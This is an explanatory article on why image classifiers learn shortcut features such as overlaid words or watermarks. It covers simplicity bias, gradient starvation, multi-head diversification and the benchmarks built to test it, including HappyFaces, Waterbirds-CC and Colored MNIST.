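# Multi-head classifiers that resist shortcut features in image and text-image data

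## What is a shortcut feature, and why can labels fail to rule it out?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels. Its makers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure finds a rule that fits them. A shortcut feature is a property that predicts the label in those examples but not where the classifier will be used. The intended feature is the property the makers had in mind. A classifier that relies on a shortcut feature can pass every ordinary test while ignoring the intended feature.

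The company Aligned AI built an image set, HappyFaces, that isolates this problem. In its labelled part, every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it, and every non-smiling face has the word SAD. A classifier trained on these pictures to recognise expressions could learn to use the mouth, or it could learn to use the word and ignore the face. Both rules classify every labelled picture correctly, so the labels don't distinguish between them. The rules give different answers only when the word and the expression conflict, such as when a smiling face has SAD written across it.

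### How training turns labels into a rule

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which can be divided into a large backbone and a small head. The backbone uses many layers of arithmetic to turn the pixels into a list of numbers that describe the picture, called its features. The head is an output layer that turns those features into a prediction. With two labels, the head can simply compute a weighted sum of the features and convert it into a probability that the label is "happy".

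Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct label. A head that gives the correct label 99% pays a loss of 0.01, one that gives it 50% pays 0.69, and one that gives it 1% pays 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the weights of backbone and head in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss over the labelled examples:

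average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the whole network, xᵢ is the i-th picture, yᵢ its label, ℓ the loss and n the number of examples. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises this average with a single model.

The loss formula contains only the network's outputs and the labels, so two networks that give the same probabilities on every training picture have the same loss, even if they depend on different pixels. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists this among the reasons networks learn shortcuts, since a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives pictures and labels but no description of what makes a bird a waterbird.

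The labelled examples are the source data. The target data are the pictures the classifier will process in use, which usually have no labels.

### Four kinds of face

Two expressions and two words make four combinations. Only two of them occur in the labelled HappyFaces data.

| Expression | Word | In the source data? | Expression rule | Text rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | HAPPY | Yes, labelled "happy" | happy | happy |
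| Not smiling | SAD | Yes, labelled "not happy" | not happy | not happy |
| Smiling | SAD | No | happy | not happy |
| Not smiling | HAPPY | No | not happy | happy |

The last two rows describe conflicting images, on which the shortcut and the intended feature point to different labels. The share of conflicting images in the target data is the mix rate. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define it for any number of features, as the probability that at least two of them disagree on a target image. (A similar phrase, "mix ratio", appears elsewhere in the literature for a property of the source data, so figures from different papers need some care.)

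A shortcut's average accuracy depends on the mix rate. Suppose the makers care about expression and have 1,000 target pictures with a mix rate of 10%. The text rule gets 900 right and 100 wrong, so its accuracy is 90%, which in general is one minus the mix rate. A developer who saw that score might well be satisfied, although the classifier has learned nothing about faces and fails on every smiling person marked SAD.

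Worst-group accuracy reveals that failure. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) sorts examples into groups, one for each pairing of a label with a shortcut value, and reports accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The text rule's worst-group accuracy is 0% at any mix rate, provided the test contains some conflicting images.

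### Complete and incomplete correlation

The correlation between a shortcut and the intended feature is complete when the two agree on every source example. If some source examples break the pattern, the correlation is incomplete, and the labels provide some evidence against the shortcut.

The standard example of a shortcut that matches most but not all labels is Waterbirds, a dataset in which Sagawa and colleagues placed photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A rule that used only the background would mislabel those 56 and the landbirds on water, of which there are at least as many. That is at least 112 errors, or 2.3% of the training set, while a rule that used the bird would make none. The labels therefore provide slight evidence against the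 background rule.

Under standard training, the network fitted every training image and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst group. One explanation, from the 2024 survey, is that a large network can memorise the few exceptions and keep using the background for all other images. Several remedies therefore give the exceptions more weight during training.

When a shortcut feature correlates completely with the label, the labelled data contain no exceptions to give more weight. Daniels and colleagues treat this case separately for that reason, and the labelled HappyFaces pictures are an example of it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a correlation can be spurious (the usual word for misleading) even when the feature predicts the label perfectly, because the strength of a correlation has no bearing on whether anyone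 wanted the classifier to use it. The paper therefore rejects definitions that reserve the word for features that fail to predict.

### Why held-out source data cannot decide

Researchers usually test a network on labelled data held back from training. This catches a network that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut.

Let F be the set of all rules that the network could represent, and let L(f) be the error of rule f on the source distribution, meaning the whole population from which the source examples came. For a small number ε (epsilon), collect every rule whose error is no larger than ε:

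F(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call this the ε-optimal set. A learning problem is underspecified when the set contains rules that behave differently on other data. For the HappyFaces pictures, the expression rule and the text rule both belong to the set even at ε = 0. Among rules that depend only on the expression and the word, four fit the source labels perfectly, because the labels fix the answer in the first two rows of the table and leave the last two open. The other two rules are one that answers "happy" only when both cues are present and one that answers "happy" when either is.

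When any two rules in the set disagree on a picture, at least one of them is wrong. Each rule mislabels at most a share ε of the source distribution, so the two can disagree on at most 2ε of it, or two pictures in a hundred when ε is 1%. The same limit holds for held-out source pictures, apart from sampling noise, because they come from the same distribution. Collecting ten times as many source pictures does not help either, since the two rules agree on nearly all of the new ones too. On the target data, however, the mix rate determines how often the expression rule and the text rule disagree, which could be on half the pictures or all of them.

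*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, using drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules fit the labels equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). A simple network with three fully connected layers learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the label. A convolutional network, the type long standard for images, could not have learned position because of its design.

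The clearest case with real photographs involves overlaid text. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small source tag in a corner, which nobody had noticed. One classifier, an older type built on Fisher vectors, relied mainly on that tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" dropped sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from car to horse. The second classifier, a neural network, relied on the horse and rider and hardly reacted when the tag was removed, but it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, which it recognised partly by the padding at the picture's edges. The cut-and-paste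 test is strong evidence that the first classifier relied on the tag, because it changes only the tag. The test scores had not revealed this.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) built a problem similar to HappyFaces. They added a copyright tag to the corner of celebrity portraits and correlated its opacity with whether the person was smiling. They warn that validation images drawn from the same pool may contain the same correlation, which makes validation accuracy a poor guide for choosing which version of a model to keep.

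Models with nearly identical test scores can still perform differently on altered images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread. So the labels and the test score did not fully determine how a copy would perform on pixelated images, and the seed also made a difference. The experiment does not show that changing the seed would make a model that relies on text rely on facial expression instead. Pixelation is a general disturbance, and when one cue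 is much easier to learn than the other, most seeds may well lead to the same shortcut.

### The task decides which feature is the shortcut

In some fields, the intended feature can be defined as the causally relevant one and the shortcut as a coincidence. D'Amour and colleagues note that in medical diagnosis the structure a model should capture corresponds to causes, while in other applications it depends on the details of the task.

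Causation can't be used to identify the shortcut in the face images until someone has stated the task. Aligned AI points out that the makers might have wanted a classifier that reads the text. In that case the word is the intended feature, the smile is the shortcut, and a classifier that calls a smiling face marked SAD "happy" is wrong. The images and labels would be the same for either task. The 2024 survey makes the same point about birds, where the background is a distraction when classifying the animal but the right evidence when classifying its habitat. Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations about it.

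The same question arises with medical images. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of shortcuts in medical visual reasoning, lists arrows that point at the lesion, brand names on devices, and the small markers that record how an X-ray was taken. For those markers, it recommends first deciding whether identifying the imaging protocol is part of the task, and neutralising the text only if it is not. Calling a feature causally relevant here is a judgement about what the classifier is for, and no statistic computed from the source data can replace that judgement.

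### What a second head adds

A network with one head learns only one rule from the ε-optimal set, and that rule may not be the wanted one. Lee and colleagues instead attach several heads to one shared backbone and train each head on the same labels with its own cross-entropy loss. Suppose that after training, one head classifies by the expression and another by the word, giving the network two interpretations of its labels. The heads then disagree on a smiling face marked SAD, which lets the user see that the labels did not determine how to classify this picture.

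The user still does not know which head to trust. Swapping the two heads leaves the total source loss unchanged, so the loss cannot identify which head uses expression. Daniels and colleagues include this ambiguity in their problem statement, where the aim is to learn one classifier for each candidate feature without knowing which classifier matches which feature. Choosing between the heads requires extra information, but one label can be enough. In an example from Lee and colleagues, cows are photographed on grass and camels on sand, and the correct label for a single cow in the desert distinguishes an animal classifier from a background classifier. Training several classifiers that all fit the source data but predict differently elsewhere is called diversification, and using extra information to choose among them is called disambiguation.

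Adding a second head also does not by itself produce a second hypothesis, because the summed loss is just as low when both heads rely on the word. Networks tend to learn the simplest cue that works, which is known as simplicity bias. Lee and colleagues observe that even separately trained networks drift towards the same simple rule. Two heads trained on the HappyFaces labels alone could therefore easily both learn to classify images by their text.

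## Why does a network learn the easier of two cues?

The HappyFaces labels fit the word and the expression equally well, but gradient descent changes the weights in a way that favours one cue over the other. A model with only two weights is enough to see how.

### A model with two inputs

Logistic regression is a head without a backbone: its score is a weighted sum of the inputs themselves. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let both inputs match it on every source example: the large cue x₁ always equals 5y, and the small cue x₂ always equals y. Write m for y times the score, so that m = 5w₁ + w₂. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

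Δw₁ = η × 5 × p

Δw₂ = η × 1 × p

where p = 1/(1 + eᵐ) is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label.

Both changes contain the same p, so w₁ grows five times as fast as w₂ at every step. If both weights start from zero, w₁ stays five times as large as w₂ throughout training. Each cue contributes its weight times its value to the score. On a conflicting example with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −1, the large cue therefore adds 25 for every 1 that the small cue subtracts, so the large cue determines the prediction on every such example.

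By the time the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, its weights are about 0.88 for the large cue and 0.18 for the small one. On the conflicting example, it gives 98.6% to the label that the large cue indicates. A model with only the small cue would need a weight of 4.6 to reach 99%. With the large cue present, the small cue's weight now grows very slowly because p has shrunk to 0.01.

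This result depends on both cues being perfect. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so it has no lowest point, and the balance between the weights depends on the path training takes from zero. If each cue is sometimes wrong, and not always on the same examples, the average loss has a single lowest point. Multiplying an input by five then divides its best weight by five, so a larger input has no lasting advantage in a linear model. A practitioner could also remove the imbalance by rescaling the inputs, but a photograph doesn't come with "text" and "expression" as two separate numbers.

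### One straight cut or several

For deep networks, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by how many linear pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the labels using that cue. The simplest cue needs one. A cue along which the labels alternate in five bands needs four, so it counts as more complex.

Each image in their experiment stacks a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) learned to classify these images perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the vehicle halves among the images, so that the vehicles no longer matched the labels, the networks' outputs stayed essentially the same. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing. GoogLeNet reached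 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicle halves to learn from, so the vehicles were learnable too.

Experiments on artificial data suggest that networks can favor a simple cue even when it predicts the label less well, which counts against the idea that the digit won because it was a slightly better predictor. In one experiment, the data contained a simple cue that predicted the label 95% of the time and several seven-band cues that each predicted it perfectly. Small networks could learn the banded cues to 100% test accuracy when the simple cue was absent. Adding the simple cue lowered their accuracy to about 95%, even on test data from the same source as the training data, and scrambling that cue lowered it to 50%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome.

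Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and d inputs. After training, the weights on the simple input are roughly √d times as large as those on a three-band input, which barely change from their random starting values.

The strength of the bias on ordinary photographs is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and rigorously establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that most earlier measures of the bias need carefully controlled datasets. It proposes a frequency-based measure instead, and distinguishes the role of the bias in different kinds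 of image task.

### Gradient starvation

In the two-input model, every update contained the factor p, which shrinks as soon as any cue classifies the examples correctly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how a frequent feature slows the learning of a rare one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gave a more general account. Once a network has learned one feature, the examples containing it have a low loss and contribute little to the gradient, leaving too little signal to learn anything else about them.

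Their definition uses the strength of each feature, s₁ and s₂, which is roughly how far the network's outputs move when training adjusts the weights in that feature's direction. Let z₂* be the fully trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 when

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's response to feature 2, even though feature 2 has not changed. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for the case where feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features overlap slightly in the examples. The proof covers two labels and two features, and it assumes a network so wide that its output is practically a linear function of its weights.

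Their illustration shows how little it takes. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two arrangements of points in a plane, which differed only by a slight shift. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the labels, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. In the other, the shift opened a gap of 0.1, and the network used the horizontal axis alone. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser all failed to bring back the curved boundary. (Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be helpful: if the dominant feature also holds on the target data, the network avoids fitting weaker features that might be noise.)

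*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) later applied the same idea to transformers, the networks behind current language models. It argues that the loss curves much more steeply along directions that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning, so the gradient mostly reflects syntax and the network learns meaning more slowly. The paper assumes this difference in steepness and checks it by measurement.

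### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity and strength both describe how easily a cue can be extracted. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this property availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the source label. They generated data from two cues and varied each property independently. The intended cue was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was right at most that often, but they amplified it by a chosen factor before mixing both cues into the input.

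When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. At an amplification of 64 and a predictivity of 85%, this bias increased as the researchers added layers. Linear models showed little bias, as expected when both cues are noisy, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity was enough to produce it.

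In a theoretical analysis of wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common nonlinearity, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ. Here a is the cue's amplification, and μ is the distance of its average value from zero in standard deviations, which increases with predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of the analysis's measure of sensitivity, so the rule identifies which cue has the advantage but gives little information about the size of that advantage.

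Size is one source of availability in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a coloured circle and a coloured square on each picture and trained ResNet-18, a common small network, to classify by colour. The network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. In a second experiment, they used photographs from Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive and varying how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking away its colour restored some of that accuracy. They found a similar pattern in celebrity portraits, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the extra cue.

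A cue's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the true label when measured on existing data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) computed an availability score for shortcut labels and found that the score rose when the shortcut correlated more closely with the true label. On Waterbirds, the score also did not detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

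### When every cue predicts equally well

When two cues are completely correlated, both are right on every source example, so a difference in predictivity can't explain which one the network learns. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built such training sets from simple drawings whose colour, shape, scale and orientation all matched the label. They tested the trained networks on every combination of the cues and scored the answers against each cue separately.

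The networks relied far more on colour than on any other cue. All three designs classified by colour with nearly 100% accuracy. For two of them, accuracy on the other cues was 33.3%, which is what a rule based only on colour would score by chance with three labels. The third, a ResNet-20, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue was as dominant as colour had been. The ranking was largely the same for all three designs and over ten random starts.

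To find out what made colour easy to learn, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could fit each cue's labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 parameters were not enough for orientation. Networks preferred the cues in the same order, with colour first.

None of these experiments compares overlaid words with facial expressions. A printed word looks much the same on every face, while mouths differ from person to person, so the word is probably the simpler cue in HappyFaces. Its size and contrast would also affect how easy it is to learn.

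More data can sometimes overcome the bias. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the rule and the corrections for its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut is right 95% of the time, and the intended rule is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per label, so the intended rule gives the shorter description after roughly 35,000 examples. If the two cues are completely correlated, the shortcut needs no corrections, and its description stays shorter however many examples are added.

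On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved between features in the order this theory predicts. Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, kept relying on a cue that was 95% accurate, although they had enough data to learn the perfect ones. The two results are compatible if that training set was still below the crossover point. The theory also implies that limiting the data can keep a network from learning an unreliable cue when that cue is the more complex one.

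### Does the bias come from training or from the network?

Part of the bias seems to exist before training, so replacing gradient descent with another training procedure might not remove all of it. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research which found that networks with random weights compute mostly simple functions, and which traced this effect to activation functions such as ReLU. Scimeca and colleagues use a related result that the probability of random weights producing a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Complex functions are therefore exponentially rare among possible settings of the weights.

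Training still plays a part. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that one can build networks by hand that generalise arbitrarily badly, so the architecture does not force a simple solution. The choice of optimiser may also matter in some cases. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) takes the competition between simple shortcuts and complex rules as established and compares update rules. Some responses are common to all of them, and others are specific to one optimiser. Changing the optimiser is therefore worth trying, but the evidence gives no reason to rely on it.

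### Why different random starts do not help

An ordinary ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Averaging cancels errors that the networks make independently. If every network classifies by the word on the face, they all make the same error on a smiling face marked SAD, and averaging does not remove it.

Teney and colleagues measured how rarely changing a network's random seed changes the cue it learns. Each of their pictures combined a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle, all of which matched the label. They trained 32 networks that differed only in their random seed, then tested them on each part with the other three scrambled. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this test.

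| Part of the picture | Accuracy when only this part is informative in training | Best of 32 networks trained on all four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| House number | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 51.2% |
| Vehicle | 68.7% | 50.1% |

The right-hand column gives the best network's score on each part, so none of the 32 networks had learned anything useful about the other three parts. Dropout raised the scores on those parts to between 53% and 55%. Spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues designed to counter gradient starvation, left them at about 50%.

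Scimeca and colleagues found one reason why networks learn the easier cue. They took networks that already classified by shape, scale or orientation, disturbed their weights, and resumed training on images in which all the cues matched the label. With larger disturbances, the networks moved towards classifying by colour. Networks that already classified by colour continued to do so even after large disturbances. The region of weights from which training leads to colour is much wider than the regions for the other cues, so a random start will usually fall inside it.

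Averaging the predictions of several networks would help little even if a random start occasionally led to the expression rule. If one start in a hundred did so, an ensemble of ten would contain such a network about 10% of the time, and the other nine members would outvote it. Ordinary ensembles often improve accuracy, but Shah and colleagues found that theirs still did not use the complex cues. They suggest that the gain comes from combining several simple, noisy cues, such as colour and texture.

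Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Agree to Disagree* that simplicity bias can also cause a shared backbone to discard a feature during its own training, after which no head can recover it.

### Words and marks in real images

The horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined had source tags by accident. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the dataset's makers collected pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark. The case only partly fits an account based on neural networks, because the older classifier relied on the tag and the neural network did not. Shortcut learning is therefore not limited to deep networks, and a classifier does not always rely on a small mark in the corner when one is present.

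Hospital X-rays also contain marks. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. In three of five comparisons, AUC was significantly lower at outside hospitals than on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A network trained on two of the systems had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two and 0.815 at the third.

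Part of the explanation is that a network could identify which of those two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was much more common in one of them, so the hospital was a useful clue to the diagnosis. When Zech and colleagues resampled the data to create a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the two, performance improved on held-out images from those hospitals but not on images from the third. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. There is weaker evidence that they relied on the metal markers technicians place in the picture to show left and right. Maps of the network's activity highlighted these markers, but other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

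The best-measured case is a watermark in ImageNet's training pictures for the class "carton". Many of these pictures have Chinese characters across the centre, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that ResNet-50 focused on this watermark. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one, and the network recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% across all classes.

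They then overlaid a transparent Chinese watermark on every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across all the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons, however, rose by 40 points, so the watermark must have done more than cover part of the object. Its words differed from those in the training images, so the presence of a watermark mattered more than its content.

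*Mark My Words* (2023) disputes the common belief that the Chinese watermarks affect only the carton class. *MiMu* (2025) notes that a watermark's style, meaning and location all influence how strongly a model relies on it.

### Do newer models still rely on such marks?

In tests by Li and colleagues, larger models and larger training sets reduced the effect but did not remove it. The table lists six of their models. ViT stands for vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet. The letter and number at the end of a ViT model's name give the model's size and the size of the image patches it processes.

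| Model | Images used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Change with watermark (points) | Change on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 3.6 billion images, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
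| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion captioned images | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

The newer models rely less on the watermark, but the improvement is smaller when measured by accuracy on cartons than by the overall drop in accuracy. The watermark lowers MAE's overall accuracy by only 3.5 points but raises its accuracy on cartons by 30 points. CLIP learns from images and their captions and was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in its web-scale training data too, so collecting more images from the web had brought in the same correlation.

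A more recent test gives a mixed answer. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, trained small classifiers on top of three fixed backbones. Text watermarks cost the classifier built on DINOv2, a backbone trained on images alone, no accuracy. The classifiers built on CLIP and SigLIP, whose training includes captions, did lose accuracy. Training without captions can't be the whole explanation, since ResNet-50 also learned without them and had the largest drop in the table above. (Models that handle text as well as images can also go wrong by taking the words in a picture at face value.)

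Larger networks also keep using shortcuts other than marks. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) examined reliance on particular spatial frequencies, meaning fine or coarse patterns in an image. ResNet-50 recognised 96% of airliners in the original pictures and 98% when all but a selected set of frequencies had been filtered out. It has more capacity than ResNet-18 but still used such shortcuts for many classes.

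If one easy cue is removed, a network may rely on the next easiest instead. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the cues that matched the label, networks relied on scale, and on faces gender replaced ethnicity. Li and colleagues found that many methods meant to prevent shortcuts reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on another. In response, they proposed Last Layer Ensemble, a method with several output layers. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a theory of when this substitution happens.

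## Which test images show whether a classifier uses the shortcut?

An ordinary photograph contains many cues, so a correct answer rarely reveals which ones a classifier used. Researchers therefore build image sets around two cues they choose. The cues are perfectly correlated in the source data. In the target data, researchers recombine them so that some images contain conflicting cues, and the classifier's answers on those images show which cue it follows.

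The simplest such set consists of points on a plane rather than images. Lee and colleagues put the source points in the upper-left and lower-right quarters and gave each quarter its own label, so a source point's horizontal and vertical positions predict its label equally well. Target points fall in all four quarters. Daniels and colleagues later replaced the spread-out points with a tight cluster in the middle of each quarter, which makes each coordinate more like a feature with two distinct values. The change may also favour their method, ACE, which looks for boundaries that run through regions with few points.

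### HappyFaces

Aligned AI's announcement of HappyFaces, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, describes a labelled set, an unlabelled set with pictures of all four combinations, and a validation set with equal numbers of each. The company also kept back a test set of similar composition.

A method may train on both the labelled and unlabelled pictures, but it isn't given the combination of word and expression in each unlabelled picture. It must produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. The benchmark is a simplified model of a system that encounters ambiguous cases in use. The method retrains once on all the unlabelled pictures, and then a person answers one question about which of the two classifications was wanted.

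Aligned AI varies the mix rate of the unlabelled pictures and gives more credit for success at low rates, where a method has fewer conflicting pictures to learn from. It set two measures of performance:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right on more than 90% of the test images
- the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method scores 1

At a mix rate of 0%, the unlabelled pictures contain no conflicts, so they provide no more information than the labelled ones about how the two features differ. The company eventually wants a method that can detect the ambiguity from a single conflicting image.

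### Where the 0.75 floor comes from

Suppose both heads classify images by the word. On the balanced validation set, their predictions match the word 100% of the time and the expression 50% of the time. Their average accuracy is therefore 75%, even though the method has found only one feature.

The same score results from any two identical heads that have learned the source labels. When word and expression agree, such heads are right about both. On a conflicting image, any answer is right about one feature and wrong about the other, so two identical answers always earn one point out of two. If r is the share of conflicting images in the test set, the score is

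(1 − r) × 1 + r × ½ = 1 − r/2

When half of the test images are conflicting (r = 50%), two identical heads score 75%. If only 10% were conflicting, they would score 95%. A balanced validation set keeps this minimum score at 75%, however rare conflicts are in the unlabelled training images.

Two different heads can't score lower than this if they classify every non-conflicting image correctly. The scorer uses whichever matching of heads to features earns more points. If one matching earns less than half the points on the conflicting images, the opposite matching earns more than half.

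Aligned AI also warns in its announcement that "mostly random behaviour" can reach 75%, and refers readers to the benchmark's readme for details. Heads score about 75% if they guess only on the conflicting images, but about 50% if they guess on every image. The 75% floor therefore applies to methods that have at least learned the labelled data.

The floor also affects how to read the averaged measure, because a method whose heads never separate still scores 0.75. A method that scored 0.75 below a mix rate of 10% and 1 above it would average 0.917. That is slightly more than the average for a method whose two classifiers were each right 91% of the time at every mix rate. But the first method would miss the 90% threshold in the lowest third of the range, while the second would pass it throughout.

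### Coloured digits and joined images

Other sets use small standard images, which makes the cues easy to control. Pagliardini and colleagues built three such sets from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

In the source data of Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour. For example, all the 1s are pink and all the 5s are orange. In the test data, the shape of the digit determines the label and the colour is random. If all ten colours are equally likely, nine in ten test images are conflicting, and a classifier that uses only colour gets 10% right.

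The other two sets join pairs of images, much as Shah and colleagues did with digits and vehicles. One joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST, a clothing image collection. Daniels and colleagues describe these clothes as tops and bottoms. The other joins the digit to a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Both halves match the label in the source data, but in the test data the clothing or vehicle determines the label and the digit is random, so about half the images are conflicting.

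Pagliardini and colleagues checked that standard training produces networks that rely on these shortcuts. Accuracy was 12.3% on Colored MNIST, 52.9% on digits with clothing and 50.0% on digits with vehicles, all close to guessing. Without this check, a good score for a new method would be weak evidence that the method helped, since networks might have learned the intended feature even with standard training.

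The choice of unlabelled images also varies. Pagliardini and colleagues took them from the test distribution in some experiments, and in others joined digits to images of categories absent from both the training and the test data, such as frogs and cats. A frog is neither a car nor a truck, so a frog next to a 0 is not a conflicting image in the usual sense. The second version is a harder test, and its results are not comparable with those from the first.

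### Deleting the exceptions from real photographs

A researcher can also take an existing dataset in which two features mostly agree and remove every source example in which they don't. Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds-CC (CC for "complete correlation") this way. Its source data contain only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, while its target data also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

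CelebA-CC starts from CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels each. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes the usual task as recognising blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. The CC version keeps only blond women and dark-haired men in the source data, so blond men and dark-haired women appear only in the target data.

| Image set | Intended feature | Shortcut feature | Conflicting images in the target data |
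|---|---|---|---|
| HappyFaces | Smiling or not (benchmark scores both features) | The word HAPPY or SAD | Mix rate varies; two equal groups in the validation set |
| Colored MNIST | Shape of the digit | Colour | About 90% if colours are equally likely |
| Digits with clothing | Coat or dress | 0 or 1 | About 50%, in two equal groups |
| Digits with vehicles | Car or truck | 0 or 1 | About 50%, in two equal groups |
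| Waterbirds-CC | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | At a mix rate of 50%: 40% landbirds on water, 10% waterbirds on land |
| CelebA-CC | Blond or not | Gender | At a mix rate of 50%: 49% dark-haired women, 1% blond men |

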